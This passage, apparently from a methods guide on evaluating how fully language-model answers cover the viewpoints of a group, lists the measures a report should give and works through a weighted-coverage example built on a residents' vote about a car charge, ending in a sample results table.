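- Plain and weighted coverage, with the number of viewpoints and the source of the weights.
- Validity and the length of the response, so that readers can spot padding.
- The number of people behind each viewpoint, and the score with a higher minimum. With 60 participants, a minimum of 5% means three people.
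- The range of scores across reasonable ways of grouping the participants.
- The threshold for counting a view as covered. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered theirs from 4 to between 3.6 and 3.9, the new rankings had a typical correlation of only 0.64 with the original on the full set of questions, although the top three models stayed the same.
- For an automated judge, the model, its exact instructions, the matching rule and how often it agreed with people.
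- A human comparison. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* divides a model's coverage by that of an equally large sample of human writing. For a viewpoint test, people could write responses of the same length that try to set out every side.

Weighted coverage needs an adjustment when the weights come from votes in a Polis conversation, because one person can agree with several positions and the shares can add up to more than 100%. In OvertonBench they add up to exactly 100%, since each person is in only one group. Suppose a panel of 300 residents votes on the three positions on the car charge, and 60% support the charge, 40% think it punishes people who must drive and 24% want to ban cars instead. The simplest solution is to divide by the total of 124%, so a response that includes the first two positions has a weighted coverage of 100/124, or 0.81.

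The report for that response could then look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain coverage of positions | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| Weighted coverage | 0.81, with shares divided by their total |
| Validity | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| Shared concerns mentioned | 0 of 3 |
| Smallest viewpoint | Ban cars instead, 72 of 300 residents |
| Coverage with other groupings | 0.67 to 1.00; the list loses the ban if groups A and C merge and nobody checks for missing views |
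| Who decided | Language-model judge, with a sample checked by residents who hold each view |
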